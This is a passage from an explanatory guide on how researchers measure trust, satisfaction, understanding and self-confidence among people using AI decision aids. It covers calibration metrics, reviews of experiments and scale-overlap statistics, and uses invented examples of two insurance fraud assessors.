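| What the person is judging | Item | What could raise the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task alone | I can judge claims correctly without the aid | Practice on claims |
| Doing the task with the system | I can judge claims correctly with the aid | A more accurate aid |
| Operating the system | I can look up why the aid marked a claim | Training on the software |
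| One particular answer | I am sure that this claim is fraudulent | An obvious forgery |
| The system | I am confident in the aid | A run of correct verdicts |

The last item measures trust. Theories of reliance need the first item, because people decide whether to use a system by comparing what it can do with what they could do without it. Marek rated his unaided ability at 2 out of 7, so these theories predict he will use the aid a lot. If the researcher had asked how confident he was working with the aid, he might have answered 6, and the theories would wrongly predict that he would not use it.

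The fourth item can serve the same purpose for decisions about single cases, as long as people answer it before they see the system's output. If they answer it afterwards, their certainty also reflects what they think of the system.

A few words in an item can rule out most of these misreadings. For example, in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) asked people how confident they were in their ability to do the task "without automation".

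### Naming the task and its difficulty

Confidence in one's ability to do a particular task is what psychologists call self-efficacy. Albert Bandura, who introduced the term in the 1970s, advised researchers to name a specific task and to ask about several levels of difficulty, since many people feel sure only of the easy cases. He also recommended asking what people can do now, on a scale from 0 to 100. Dana might answer like this:

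| I can tell, without the aid, whether a claim is fraudulent when... | Certainty (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| it involves one car and a printed receipt | 95 |
| it involves several cars and the witnesses disagree | 70 |
| everyone involved has agreed on the same false story | 30 |

If the questionnaire had a single item about "claims", Dana would have to average these in her head, and the researcher would not know which claims she was thinking of.

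Participants in Patton's third experiment were less confident when the task was harder. They had to identify a hostile ship and could switch on an automated aid. Their average confidence in doing this without the aid, on a five-point scale, was 3.31 with 2 ships, 2.37 with 15 and 2.17 with 28. Patton also included a self-efficacy item, rated from 0 to 100, that specified the task and excluded the aid. To follow Bandura's advice fully, the item would also have to state the number of ships.

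The US National Cancer Institute's *Self Efficacy*, a guide to measures for health research, describes a single self-efficacy item or a scale of about four items as enough to predict one specific behaviour.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

People with well-calibrated confidence are right about 70 percent of the time when they say they are 70 percent sure, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) puts it. The simplest measure of calibration is

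bias = mean confidence − proportion correct

Suppose Dana and Marek each judge 20 claims without the aid and say after each one how likely their answer is to be right. The scale starts at 50 percent because anyone less than 50 percent sure of one of two answers should switch to the other.

| | Dana | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 92% | 58% |
| Correct judgements | 16 of 20 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
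| Bias | +12 points | −12 points |

Dana is overconfident and Marek is underconfident. Their earlier ratings of 6 and 2 out of 7 could not have shown this, because a 6 does not correspond to any particular percentage. The group's average bias is zero, so a researcher who reported only that would conclude that both judge themselves well. With 20 claims each, a bias of 12 points could easily be due to luck, so a manager should test both further before telling Dana to doubt herself.

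A person's own errors can cancel out in the same way. Imagine an assessor who is 60 percent sure of ten judgements and gets eight right, then is 90 percent sure of ten others and gets seven right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75 percent, so the bias is zero, yet this assessor is more often right when less sure. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the expected calibration error to detect this. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here both gaps are 20 points, so the error is also 20 points.

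This measure needs many answers. Even if someone's true accuracy in a bin is exactly the 70 percent they state, their observed accuracy over ten answers will differ from it by about 11 percentage points on average, by chance.

Judging whether someone's self-confidence is well calibrated also requires measuring how well they perform without the aid. When Marek accepted all the aid's verdicts, he got 90 percent of claims right. Comparing his 58 percent confidence with that figure would make him look underconfident by 32 points, even though most of that gap comes from the aid. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* points out that two people can hand in identical AI-assisted work and still differ greatly in how well they could do without the AI.

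In a fair test of how well people work alone, everyone gets comparable cases with the system switched off. Picking out the cases in which people happened to work alone is not enough. In Patton's second experiment, participants were right 43 percent of the time with the automation and 26 percent without it, but they had chosen when to switch it on. The unaided cases may have been easier than the rest, or may have come mostly from people who were better at the task.

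### Feedback and comparison with the machine

Using a system can raise or lower self-confidence in several ways, most directly through feedback. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which people's self-confidence rose after feedback that they had been right and fell after feedback that they had been wrong. It also fell when the AI became less accurate, because the worse AI led to more wrong joint decisions and so to more negative feedback.

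The opposite result would also have been plausible, because people who compare themselves with a failing machine should look better to themselves, and a very good machine could make its users feel incompetent. Patton asked for this comparison directly in two items, including "I am better than the automation at this task". These items cannot replace a rating of self-confidence, because agreement can rise when the automation gets worse, even if the person's view of themselves stays the same.

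Feedback can also improve calibration. Ma and colleagues had people predict, without any AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared three ways to correct their confidence:

- thinking of reasons why their prediction might be wrong
- betting coins on each prediction
- seeing after each prediction whether they had been right, over-confident or under-confident, with a summary after each batch

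Compared with no help, the first and last methods brought confidence closer to accuracy. People found thinking of reasons more demanding and liked it less, so feedback is the better choice when somebody knows the right answers. At Dana's firm, investigators may take months to determine whether a claim was fraudulent.

### Overestimating work done with AI

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research suggesting that relying on external systems can inflate people's sense of what they know and lead them to mistake information from those systems for their own competence.

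In the first experiment in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, so they had few chances to notice a mistake.

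The second experiment added a group that worked alone, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores just as much as people who used ChatGPT, which gives no reason to think that ChatGPT increased the bias. The bias had looked larger with AI in the first experiment, but that was a less fair comparison because the people without AI came from an older study by other researchers.

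The two groups may still have overestimated their scores for different reasons. People who worked alone could only have overrated themselves. People in the first experiment thought that ChatGPT would have got about 17.7 right on its own, when it averaged 13.7. (A few answers above 20 seem to have raised the average estimate slightly.) They could therefore have overestimated their joint score just by overestimating the AI, which is a problem of trust. Consistent with this, participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their joint score slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2 in both experiments.

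Self-confidence in the strict sense hardly changed. Participants estimated that they would get 11.64 questions right without AI before the first experiment, and 11.61 afterwards. Taking credit for ChatGPT's work should have raised the estimate, and feeling inferior to it should have lowered it. Both effects could have occurred in different people and cancelled out in the average. Participants may also have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Nobody tested these people without AI, but participants in the older study got 9.5 right, so the estimate was probably about two questions too high.

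People do not always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their score on a six-question test after practising with or without AI. On average, they underestimated their score by 0.93 questions after practising without AI and by 0.53 after practising with AI alone. The five groups in the study did not differ significantly. The smaller underestimate after practising with AI alone is what one would expect if AI inflates confidence, but it is weak evidence, because picking the most interesting pair from five groups will often produce a gap like this.

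Some people can misjudge their total score and still sense which answers are wrong. One measure of this is the probability that a person gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, it averaged 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without, so neither group had much sense of which answers to check.

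### Loss of practice

Calibration can get worse while the confidence rating stays the same. Suppose Dana uses the aid for a year and gets out of practice, so her unaided accuracy drops from 80 to 70 percent. If her confidence stays at 92 percent, her overconfidence has grown from 12 to 22 points, but a confidence questionnaire would show no change.

Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48 percent better in mathematics while they had ChatGPT, but 17 percent worse in a later exam than students who had never had it. Those students probably learned less in the first place, rather than losing a skill they already had. In either case, a score from before the system was introduced may no longer describe what its users can do.

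### When the AI displays its own confidence

Many decision aids show a percentage next to each verdict. Li and colleagues tested whether people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the number on the screen. Their 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, in three stages of 40 questions:

1. Participants worked alone.
2. They answered each question and rated their confidence, and then saw the AI's answer and its confidence.
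3. They worked alone again.

In the second stage, the AI was right on 80 percent of the questions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4 percent. Participants were right about 64 percent of the time on their own. Half of them learned after each question whether they had been right. The AI advised some participants, decided jointly with others and made the decision itself for the rest, but its role made no detectable difference.

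For each stage, the researchers calculated how far a participant's average confidence was from the AI's 80.4 percent. The table shows how much this distance had shrunk since the first stage, in standard deviations:

| | While working with the AI | Working alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's, and without feedback most of the change remained after the AI was removed. Their accuracy did not change. They rated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer, so any influence must have carried over from earlier questions.

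When the AI was an adviser, people also rated their confidence in the final decision. These ratings differed from the AI's confidence by only 3.0 points on average, compared with 7.9 points for people's confidence in their own first answers. Confidence in doing the task with a system is therefore an even poorer measure of self-confidence when the system displays its own confidence as a percentage.

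The experiment does not prove that the displayed number caused the change. Every participant saw the same AI, and most began with less confidence than it displayed, so anything that made people more confident, including 40 questions of practice, would also have brought them closer to the AI's 80 percent. Li and colleagues reply that some participants who began with more confidence than the AI became less confident, but people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway. A stronger test would show some participants an AI with 65 percent confidence and others an AI with 90 percent, and check whether the two groups' own confidence diverged. The lasting change is still a good reason to be careful with ratings that people give after using such a system.

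Whether moving towards the AI helps depends on where a person starts. In these invented examples, each person moves halfway to 80 percent. The last column shows how many real participants were in each position while working with the AI.

| Starting position | Accuracy | Confidence | Error | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, more confident than the AI | 65% | 90% → 85% | 25 → 20 points | 25 |
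| Overconfident, less confident than the AI | 64% | 70% → 75% | 6 → 11 points | 201 |
| Underconfident, less confident than the AI | 70% | 60% → 70% | 10 → 0 points | 44 |
| Underconfident, more confident than the AI | 94% | 90% → 85% | 4 → 9 points | 0 |

Moving closer made calibration worse for about three quarters of the participants. It helped the 25 and, up to a point, the 44. If the person in the third row went all the way to 80 percent, they would be as overconfident as they had been underconfident.

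Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident users an AI that expresses less confidence. This could correct users' view of themselves, but it would misinform them about the AI if the AI displayed less confidence than its accuracy warrants. Giving users feedback on their own accuracy avoids this problem.

### Ratings after each answer and established questionnaires

To follow confidence during a task, researchers usually ask for one rating after each answer. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (Dechant, Poeller and colleagues, 2023) checked such ratings against longer questionnaires. In the online study, 146 people decided whether tweets were too offensive to publish, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 90 percent of the time in one round and 60 percent in the other. After each decision, before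 learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in the decision. At the end, they completed questionnaires on trust in other people, trust in machines and self-esteem.

People's average trust and confidence ratings correlated at only 0.20, so they did not treat the two questions as the same. Trust ratings also correlated with scores on the questionnaire on trust in machines. The paper calls this correlation negative but prints it as 0.212, and a positive correlation fits its conclusions better.

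Confidence ratings were unrelated to self-esteem, but this does not necessarily make them a poor measure of self-confidence. Sociologist Morris Rosenberg's self-esteem questionnaire asks how people feel about themselves in general, and someone can like themselves and still be unsure whether a tweet breaks the rules. Participants had also seen the AI's suggestion before they decided, so they were rating their certainty about an answer they had reached with help. A self-efficacy scale for judging tweets, or a test without the AI, would have been a better check on the ratings.

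Dechant and colleagues also looked for signs of confidence in how people moved the mouse. Confident people decided faster, but age, gender, the AI's accuracy and both ratings together explained only 3 percent of the variation in decision time, so for now researchers still have to ask people how confident they are.

### When to ask

A researcher who wants to predict whether people will rely on a system should ask them to rate their self-confidence before they use it. A rating taken at the end of the session may reflect the feedback they received or the confidence the system displayed. That later rating is the right one for predicting what they will do next time.

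To find out whether using the system changed self-confidence, researchers need to ask participants to rate it before and after use, with the same wording and about cases of the same difficulty. They also need a comparison group that does the task without the system, because practice alone can change the rating. If participants might repeat their first answer, researchers can ask only half of them beforehand and check whether the two halves give different ratings at the end.

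Neither rating shows whether the confidence is justified. Checking this would require Dana and Marek to judge some claims with the aid switched off, close to when they give the rating.

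## How far the four measures overlap

Trust, satisfaction, understanding and self-confidence have separate questionnaires, but some items in one could easily fit in another. Most of the examples below come from *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, which collects trust questionnaires from studies of people working with AI.

| Scale | Item | What else the item measures |
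|---|---|---|
| Muir, trust | "To what extent can the system's behavior be predicted from moment to moment?" | Self-rated understanding |
| Jian, trust | "I am familiar with the system" | Experience and self-rated understanding |
| Madsen and Gregor, trust | "I understand how the system will assist me with decisions I have to make" | Self-rated understanding |
| Madsen and Gregor, trust | "I like using the system for decision making" | Satisfaction |
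| Madsen and Gregor, trust | "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself" | Self-confidence |
| Chien, trust | "I am satisfied with the information that a smart phone provides" | Satisfaction |
| Schaefer, trust | How often a robot will "be predictable" | Self-rated understanding |
| Schaefer, trust | How often a robot will "be friendly" or "be pleasant" | Satisfaction |
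| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | From the explanation, I know how the aid works | Self-rated understanding |

The item about believing the system "rather than myself" partly measures self-confidence, because someone who doubts their own judgement would tend to believe almost any system. The short version of Schaefer's 40-item questionnaire on trust in robots leaves out "friendly" and "pleasant" but keeps "predictable", so it reduces the overlap with satisfaction but not the overlap with understanding.

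When a scale for one construct includes items about another, scores on the two scales correlate even if the constructs are unrelated. Suppose that trust and understanding are unrelated, and that any two items about the same construct correlate at 0.6. A researcher compares a four-item trust scale with a four-item understanding scale. If all the trust items are about trust, the two scores correlate at 0. If one of them is about understanding, the correlation is 0.26, and if two are, it is 0.57. The researcher might then report that people trust systems they understand, when the result comes entirely from the choice of items.

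Trust scales that include items about understanding can also distort the results of experiments. If one in four items on a trust scale is about understanding, an explanation that raised every answer about understanding by one point and had no effect on trust would still raise the scale's average by 0.25 points. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the shared items and seeing whether the effect remains.

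### Is understanding part of trust?

Some researchers would argue that items on understanding belong in a trust scale. Madsen and Gregor gave understandability its own subscale, and Lee and See counted knowledge of how automation works among the grounds for trust. Without such items, a trust scale could not distinguish Dana's informed trust from Marek's uninformed trust.

The objection is that these items always add to the trust score, even for an assessor who knows exactly how a bad aid goes wrong. Her knowledge should lower her trust, which suggests that understanding is one of the causes of trust rather than part of it. Rajaonah and colleagues, in a definition from the same collection, describe trust as a state that results from knowledge, beliefs and assessments. People also trust things they don't understand at all, as most airline passengers trust the autopilot.

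If understanding is part of trust by definition, there is no point in testing whether understanding increases trust. Asking about both and scoring them separately lets researchers test this, and has no disadvantage for those who see understanding as part of trust. The dispute is only about self-rated understanding, because trust is an attitude and a score on a prediction test can't be part of an attitude.

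### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Because of random error, even two scales that measure exactly the same thing do not correlate at 1. To estimate what the correlation would be without this error, researchers use

corrected correlation = r / √(α₁ × α₂)

where r is the observed correlation and α₁ and α₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales, usually Cronbach's alpha.

In the sentiment-classifier experiment by Schuff and colleagues, the alphas were 0.874 for PSP and 0.852 for SIPA, both measures of self-rated understanding, and 0.780 for a trust scale. For PSP and SIPA, the calculation is 0.856 / √(0.874 × 0.852) = 0.856 / 0.863, or about 0.99.

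| Pair of scales | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PSP and SIPA | 0.856 | 0.99 |
| PSP and trust | 0.558 | 0.68 |
| SIPA and trust | 0.424 | 0.52 |

By this calculation, PSP and SIPA measured almost exactly the same thing, while PSP and trust overlapped a lot but not completely. With 200 participants, the true value behind the 0.99 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.94 to the maximum of 1.

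Schuff and colleagues see PSP and SIPA as more distinct than this, because 0.856 is lower than the average correlation of 0.889 between the three facets of PSP. But the correlations between facets come from the earlier experiment with coloured shapes, in which the answers were more reliable. Correcting them as well gives values from 0.97 to 1.01 (sampling error can push a corrected correlation above 1). So after correction, SIPA is about as close to PSP as the facets of PSP are to one another.

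There is better evidence that the two scales relate differently to trust. Two measures of the same thing should correlate equally with everything else, but PSP correlated with trust significantly more strongly than SIPA did. Within SIPA, trust correlated at 0.45 with the items on predictability, 0.35 with those on understandability and 0.32 with those on transparency. Trust seems to depend more on whether people feel they can predict a system than on whether they feel they can see how it works.

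The corrected figures are rough estimates, and the three in the table cannot all be right. If PSP and SIPA correlated at 0.99 and SIPA correlated with trust at 0.52, PSP could not correlate with trust at more than about 0.63, but the figure in the table is 0.68. The trust scale is probably the weakest of the three. Schuff and colleagues report a hierarchical omega of only 0.10 for it, compared with 0.71 for PSP and 0.59 for SIPA, although its alpha of 0.78 looks acceptable. Hierarchical omega estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from a single factor common to all the items. The 0.68 may therefore be a correlation between perceived predictability and a mixture of several things.

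### The Fornell-Larcker criterion and the HTMT ratio

The Fornell-Larcker criterion tests whether a factor is more strongly related to its own items than to another factor. A factor's average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of its items' squared loadings on it. Two factors pass if the square root of each one's AVE is larger than the correlation between them.

For example, suppose three trust items have loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their squares are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.49, which average 0.59, and the square root of that is 0.77. Trust passes if its factor correlates with a satisfaction factor at 0.60, but fails if they correlate at 0.85, because the trust factor then has more in common with satisfaction than with its own items.

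Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, asked 403 US adults to rate their trust in a chatbot, but could not separate its benevolence (whether it cares about people) from its integrity. The two factors correlated at 0.966, which was higher than the square roots of their average variance extracted (0.814 and 0.899). The team therefore combined them into one factor, "human-like trust", and kept competence separate as "functionality trust".

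People may still be able to distinguish benevolence from integrity in other circumstances. Participants gave these ratings after reading a short introduction to the chatbot but before using it, so they had little reason to think it more honest than kind. Someone who had caught a friendly chatbot lying might rate the two quite differently.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, uses only the correlations between items:

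HTMT = average correlation between items of different scales / √(average correlation within scale 1 × average correlation within scale 2)

If trust items correlate with one another at 0.7, satisfaction items do too, and trust items correlate with satisfaction items at 0.2, the ratio of between-scale to within-scale correlations is about 0.29. If all the items correlate at 0.6, the ratio is 1, and the answers give no evidence that the two scales measure different things. Researchers usually treat a ratio above 0.85 as a warning, or above 0.90 when they expect the constructs to be closely related.

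If the researcher standardizes the items and uses the standardized form of alpha, HTMT and the correction for unreliability always give the same number, so reporting both amounts to a single check. The Fornell-Larcker criterion is a separate and often stricter check, because scales with weak items fail it even at moderate correlations. PSP's alpha of 0.874 implies a typical loading of about 0.73, so its corrected correlation of 0.99 with SIPA is much too high to pass.

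All three checks depend on who took part and what they used. Two different constructs can still correlate in a particular sample. An experiment that changes one rating but not the other is better evidence that two constructs differ than any cut-off for correlations. In the study by Liu and colleagues, some participants read that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese. The Chinese label slightly lowered human-like trust but had no detectable effect on functionality trust.

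### Nine questionnaires after one drive

Most studies include too few questionnaires to show how the constructs relate to one another. *Self-report measures for the assessment of human–machine interfaces in automated driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) used nine, covering usability, acceptance, user experience and trust. Each of the 57 participants made two 15-minute drives in a simulated car that drives itself but asks the driver to take over at its limits. The display followed design guidelines in one drive and was designed to break several of them in the other, with smaller symbols, almost no text and no colours to signal urgency. Participants completed all nine questionnaires after each drive.

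The nine questionnaires have 34 subscales. A factor analysis of the scores for the better display found three factors, which together accounted for 70 percent of the variation in the scores. The researchers interpreted them as the look of the design, the ease of interaction and the intention to use the system. The table shows the loadings of some of the subscales. The last column shows the share of the variation in each subscale that the three factors account for, which is the sum of the squared loadings in that row.

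| Subscale | Design | Interaction | Intention to use | Accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUS, usability | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 84% |
| Van der Laan, satisfying | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 82% |
| Chien, trust: performance | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 73% |
| Chien, trust: process | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 70% |
| Jian, distrust | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 55% |
| Jian, trust | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 9% |

The Jian trust score had almost nothing in common with the other measures. Forster and colleagues suggest that trust may be a fourth component of how people judge an automated system, or that the Jian scale is unsuitable for evaluating displays.

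The Chien scale is also meant to measure trust, but its scores overlapped heavily with usability and intention to use, probably because of its items. For example, the process subscale includes "GPS is user-friendly", which would fit equally well in a usability questionnaire. Whether trust overlaps with satisfaction therefore depends a lot on which trust scale a researcher picks.

The difference between the Jian trust and distrust scores is harder to explain. Perhaps a display that people find unclear makes the system seem misleading without making them doubt how well it drives.

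These results are tentative because the sample was so small. The 57 participants, all BMW employees, amounted to fewer than two per subscale, and the researchers cite recommendations of up to 300 participants. A loading of 0.27 in this sample could easily be close to 0 or close to 0.5 in a larger one. Only five of the 34 subscales were about trust, which made it difficult for a separate trust factor to appear. The method also forced the three factors to be uncorrelated, so it could not show how far ease of interaction and intention to use overlap.

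Forster and colleagues also cite the Fornell-Larcker criterion, but they apply a different rule, under which a subscale should load at 0.7 or more on its own factor and no more than 0.3 on the others. The van der Laan satisfying subscale fails this rule because it is related to both design and interaction, which is a reason for caution in interpreting its score.

All nine questionnaires gave the better display higher ratings, but by different amounts. These differences, in standard deviations, are rough calculations from the published averages:

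| Subscale | Advantage of the better display |
|---|---|
| PSSUQ, information quality | 1.2 |
| Van der Laan, satisfying | 1.0 |
| SUS, total score | 0.9 |
| Jian, distrust (reversed) | 0.9 |
| Jian, trust | 0.5 |
| Intention to use | 0.5 |

Satisfaction changed more than trust, which makes sense because the automation was the same in both drives. A designer who measured only trust would have underestimated how much people disliked the worse display.

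### Knowledge, trust and acceptance over time

Measuring the same people repeatedly shows whether their ratings change together. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, followed drivers' knowledge of the system alongside their attitudes to it. Acceptance is not quite the same as satisfaction, but it is close. Beggiato describes the experiment in his dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Fifty-one drivers used the same cruise control in a simulator three times over six weeks. Before the first drive, each of three groups read a different description of it:

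| Description | Mental model over the three drives | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The standard for the other two groups | Rose steadily |
| Left out real problems | Moved towards that of the correctly informed group | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Included problems that never occurred | Moved towards that of the correctly informed group | Started lower, then rose steadily |

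Understanding improved while trust fell in the group that had not been told about the problems, so trust and understanding are not always positively correlated. All three groups ended up with similar knowledge, but their trust depended on whether the system had behaved as they had been told it would.

Trust and acceptance rose and fell together in every group, so this experiment gives no reason to measure both. But it was not a good test of whether they can change independently, because a failure that makes a system less trustworthy also makes it more annoying. A better test would make the system more annoying but no less reliable, for example with a louder warning.

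In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had fifteen people read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Trust and acceptance rose until the fifth drive, after about three and a half hours of driving in total, and then levelled off. Drivers tended to forget limitations described in the manual that they had not met on the road. The trust ratings from the later drives would not have revealed this change in understanding.

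Fifteen drivers are too few to estimate how quickly people forget, but in the simulator experiment, problems that never occurred also faded from drivers' mental models. Those problems were imaginary, so forgetting them made the mental models more accurate, whereas forgetting a real problem makes a mental model less accurate.

### Trust and satisfaction in one survey

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots every day. Trust and satisfaction correlated at 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.61. Satisfaction was the average of two items, one on how much chatbots helped with tasks and one on how enjoyable they were to use, with an alpha of 0.90. Trust was a single item, "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", so its reliability is unknown. If its reliability were 0.6, correcting for measurement error in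 both measures would raise the correlation to 0.68.

In the survey, satisfaction with chatbots averaged 4.2 and trust averaged 3.2 on five-point scales, which shows that many people enjoy chatbots without trusting them much. The survey did not ask about a particular session, so its trust item is closer to measuring people's general disposition to trust chatbots than their trust after using one.

The same people rated their sense of control at 3.3, and this correlated with satisfaction at only 0.32. Perceived control differs from self-confidence, since someone can feel in charge of a chatbot and still be unable to do the task without it. But the low correlation is a reason not to assume that satisfied users also feel capable.

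### Shared-method bias and halo effects

Pyae cautions that part of the relation between the ratings may come from how he collected them. When people answer every question on the same form in one sitting, their scores will correlate if something influences all their answers, such as a good mood, a habit of choosing high numbers, or a wish to be consistent with earlier answers. Researchers call this shared-method bias.

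A halo effect is similar but comes from a general impression of the system. If Marek likes the aid, he may give it high ratings for reliability, clarity and helpfulness without considering each one. This is probably most likely when people have to rate something they can't judge. In the simulator study by Forster and colleagues, 17 of the 57 participants said they had struggled with the item "The system has integrity", and 20 with an item on whether the system used appropriate methods.

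If 60 percent of the variation in each of two scores comes from the construct it measures, 20 percent from a habit of giving high ratings, and 20 percent from random error, the observed correlation is 0.6 times the true one, plus 0.2. Alpha would be about 0.8, because a consistent habit makes the items agree just as the construct does.

| True correlation | Observed correlation | After correction for unreliability |
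|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Shared-method bias raises the observed correlation and random error lowers it, so the observed correlation is not always too high. In this example, the two effects cancel out when the true correlation is 0.50. Correcting for random error leaves the shared-method bias in place, so the corrected correlation is always too high here. The correlations of 0.99 between PSP and SIPA and 0.68 between PSP and trust could both be inflated in this way.

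Tests of understanding largely avoid the problem, because giving high ratings does not help anyone predict what a system will do. This may partly explain why perceived predictability was related to trust but hardly at all to correct predictions.

### Does feeling informed cause trust?

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether explanations increase trust by making people feel that they understand. They showed 128 people seven charts about the decisions of AI systems, such as a system that looks for defects in circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart with and without an explanation written by a language model. Each time, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the AI system worked and one about trusting its prediction.

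The explanations raised both ratings. To see whether the rise in trust came through understanding, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which goes like this:

1. Measure how much the explanations raised understanding (0.351 points).
2. Measure how much more trust rose for each extra point by which a person's understanding rose (0.682 points).
3. Multiply the two to get the indirect effect (0.239 points).
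4. Subtract the indirect effect from the total rise in trust (0.255 points), which leaves a direct effect of 0.016 points.

The direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, which suggests but does not prove that nearly all the extra trust came from feeling better informed. Only step 1 uses the experiment to establish cause, because Truss and colleagues assigned the explanations but not people's levels of understanding. Step 2 is a correlation between two ratings that people gave on the same page, and the team acknowledges that it does not establish a causal mechanism.

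A halo effect would produce the same pattern. A well-written text may give people a better impression of the whole system, and the people it impresses most would raise both ratings the most. Trust might also come first, with people feeling that they understand a model because its answers seem right. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, if the researchers had treated trust as the mediator, it would have appeared to account for about two thirds of the effect on understanding. The indirect effect is larger with understanding as the mediator, as the researchers had it, but that could be because one item measures people's views more precisely than the other.

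Some of the explanations also gave people a direct reason for trust. The one for circuit boards stated that inspectors using such images had raised their accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Reading this could increase someone's trust in the model without teaching them anything about how it works. If the sentence also made them feel better informed in general, the extra trust would appear in the analysis as an effect of understanding.

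Careless answering does not seem to explain the result. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but the pattern was much the same among those 75. It was also similar in an earlier sample of 63 people. But repeating the study with the same two items cannot show which rating influences the other.

To test the causal claim, researchers would have to change people's understanding without giving them another reason to trust or distrust the system. For example, they could train some assessors to predict the fraud aid's verdicts without telling them how accurate it is, use a prediction test to check that the training worked, and compare their trust with that of untrained assessors. Beggiato and Krems came closer by assigning drivers different descriptions, but the drivers then met failures that could have lowered their trust directly.

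### What each measure adds

If two measures were interchangeable, anything that changed one would change the other. There are several cases in which this did not happen:

| What happened | Measure that changed | Measure that did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant asked about preferences before giving advice | Satisfaction rose | Trust did not change significantly |
| A cruise control failed in a simulator | Mental models became more accurate | Trust did not change |
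| Drivers used cruise control for two months | Knowledge of some limitations faded | Trust and acceptance stayed high |
| A classifier became more random | Correct predictions fell | Perceived predictability did not change significantly |
| A classifier's explanations were heatmaps instead of bar charts | Perceived predictability rose | Trust fell |

The last case is weaker evidence than it looks because each comparison held the other rating constant, which can make two closely related ratings appear to move in opposite directions. In the other cases, some studies were small enough to miss a modest change, but together they make it unlikely that trust ratings can replace a measure of satisfaction or a test of understanding.

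Few of these studies measured self-confidence, so there is less evidence about how it overlaps with the other three measures. In Dechant and colleagues' study of offensive tweets, trust and confidence ratings were only weakly correlated, even though shared-method bias would, if anything, have raised the correlation. Self-confidence is also the only one of the four that is about the person rather than the system, so a general liking for the system should affect it least.

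In the classifier experiment, PSP scores alone explained 31 percent of the variation in trust. Adding SIPA scores would raise this to only 32 percent, calculated from the correlations among PSP, SIPA and trust. A researcher who already uses one of these questionnaires therefore has little reason to ask participants to complete the other.

In Pyae's survey, trust alone explained 25 percent of the variation in satisfaction. A model that also included how actively people checked, refined and corrected a chatbot's answers explained 44 percent. Pyae says the figure is probably too high, because the same people gave all the ratings in one survey.

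A fairer comparison uses an outcome measured outside the questionnaire, such as Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' safety margin, which was related to experienced users' mental models but not to their trust. In Beggiato's simulator experiment, drivers also did a visual task while the cruise control was on. Those who had read the correct description paid less attention to the task when a situation came up that the system might not handle. Drivers who had not been told about the problems did this only after they had met one. The correctly informed drivers' trust was rising at the time, so nobody could have judged from a high trust rating whether a driver knew when to look up.

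## How trust and self-confidence together affect reliance

Dana and Marek trust the fraud aid equally, but Dana is much more confident that she can judge claims without it. If their firm let them switch the aid off, you couldn't tell from their trust ratings which of them would do so more often. Trust ratings are generally weak predictors of dependence on automation, with an average correlation of only 0.13 across the studies Patton reviewed. The best-known explanation is that people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves.

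### The pasteurization plant

The idea comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated plant that pasteurized juice. The plant had a pump for the raw juice, a pump for steam, and a heater. Operators could run each one automatically or by hand.

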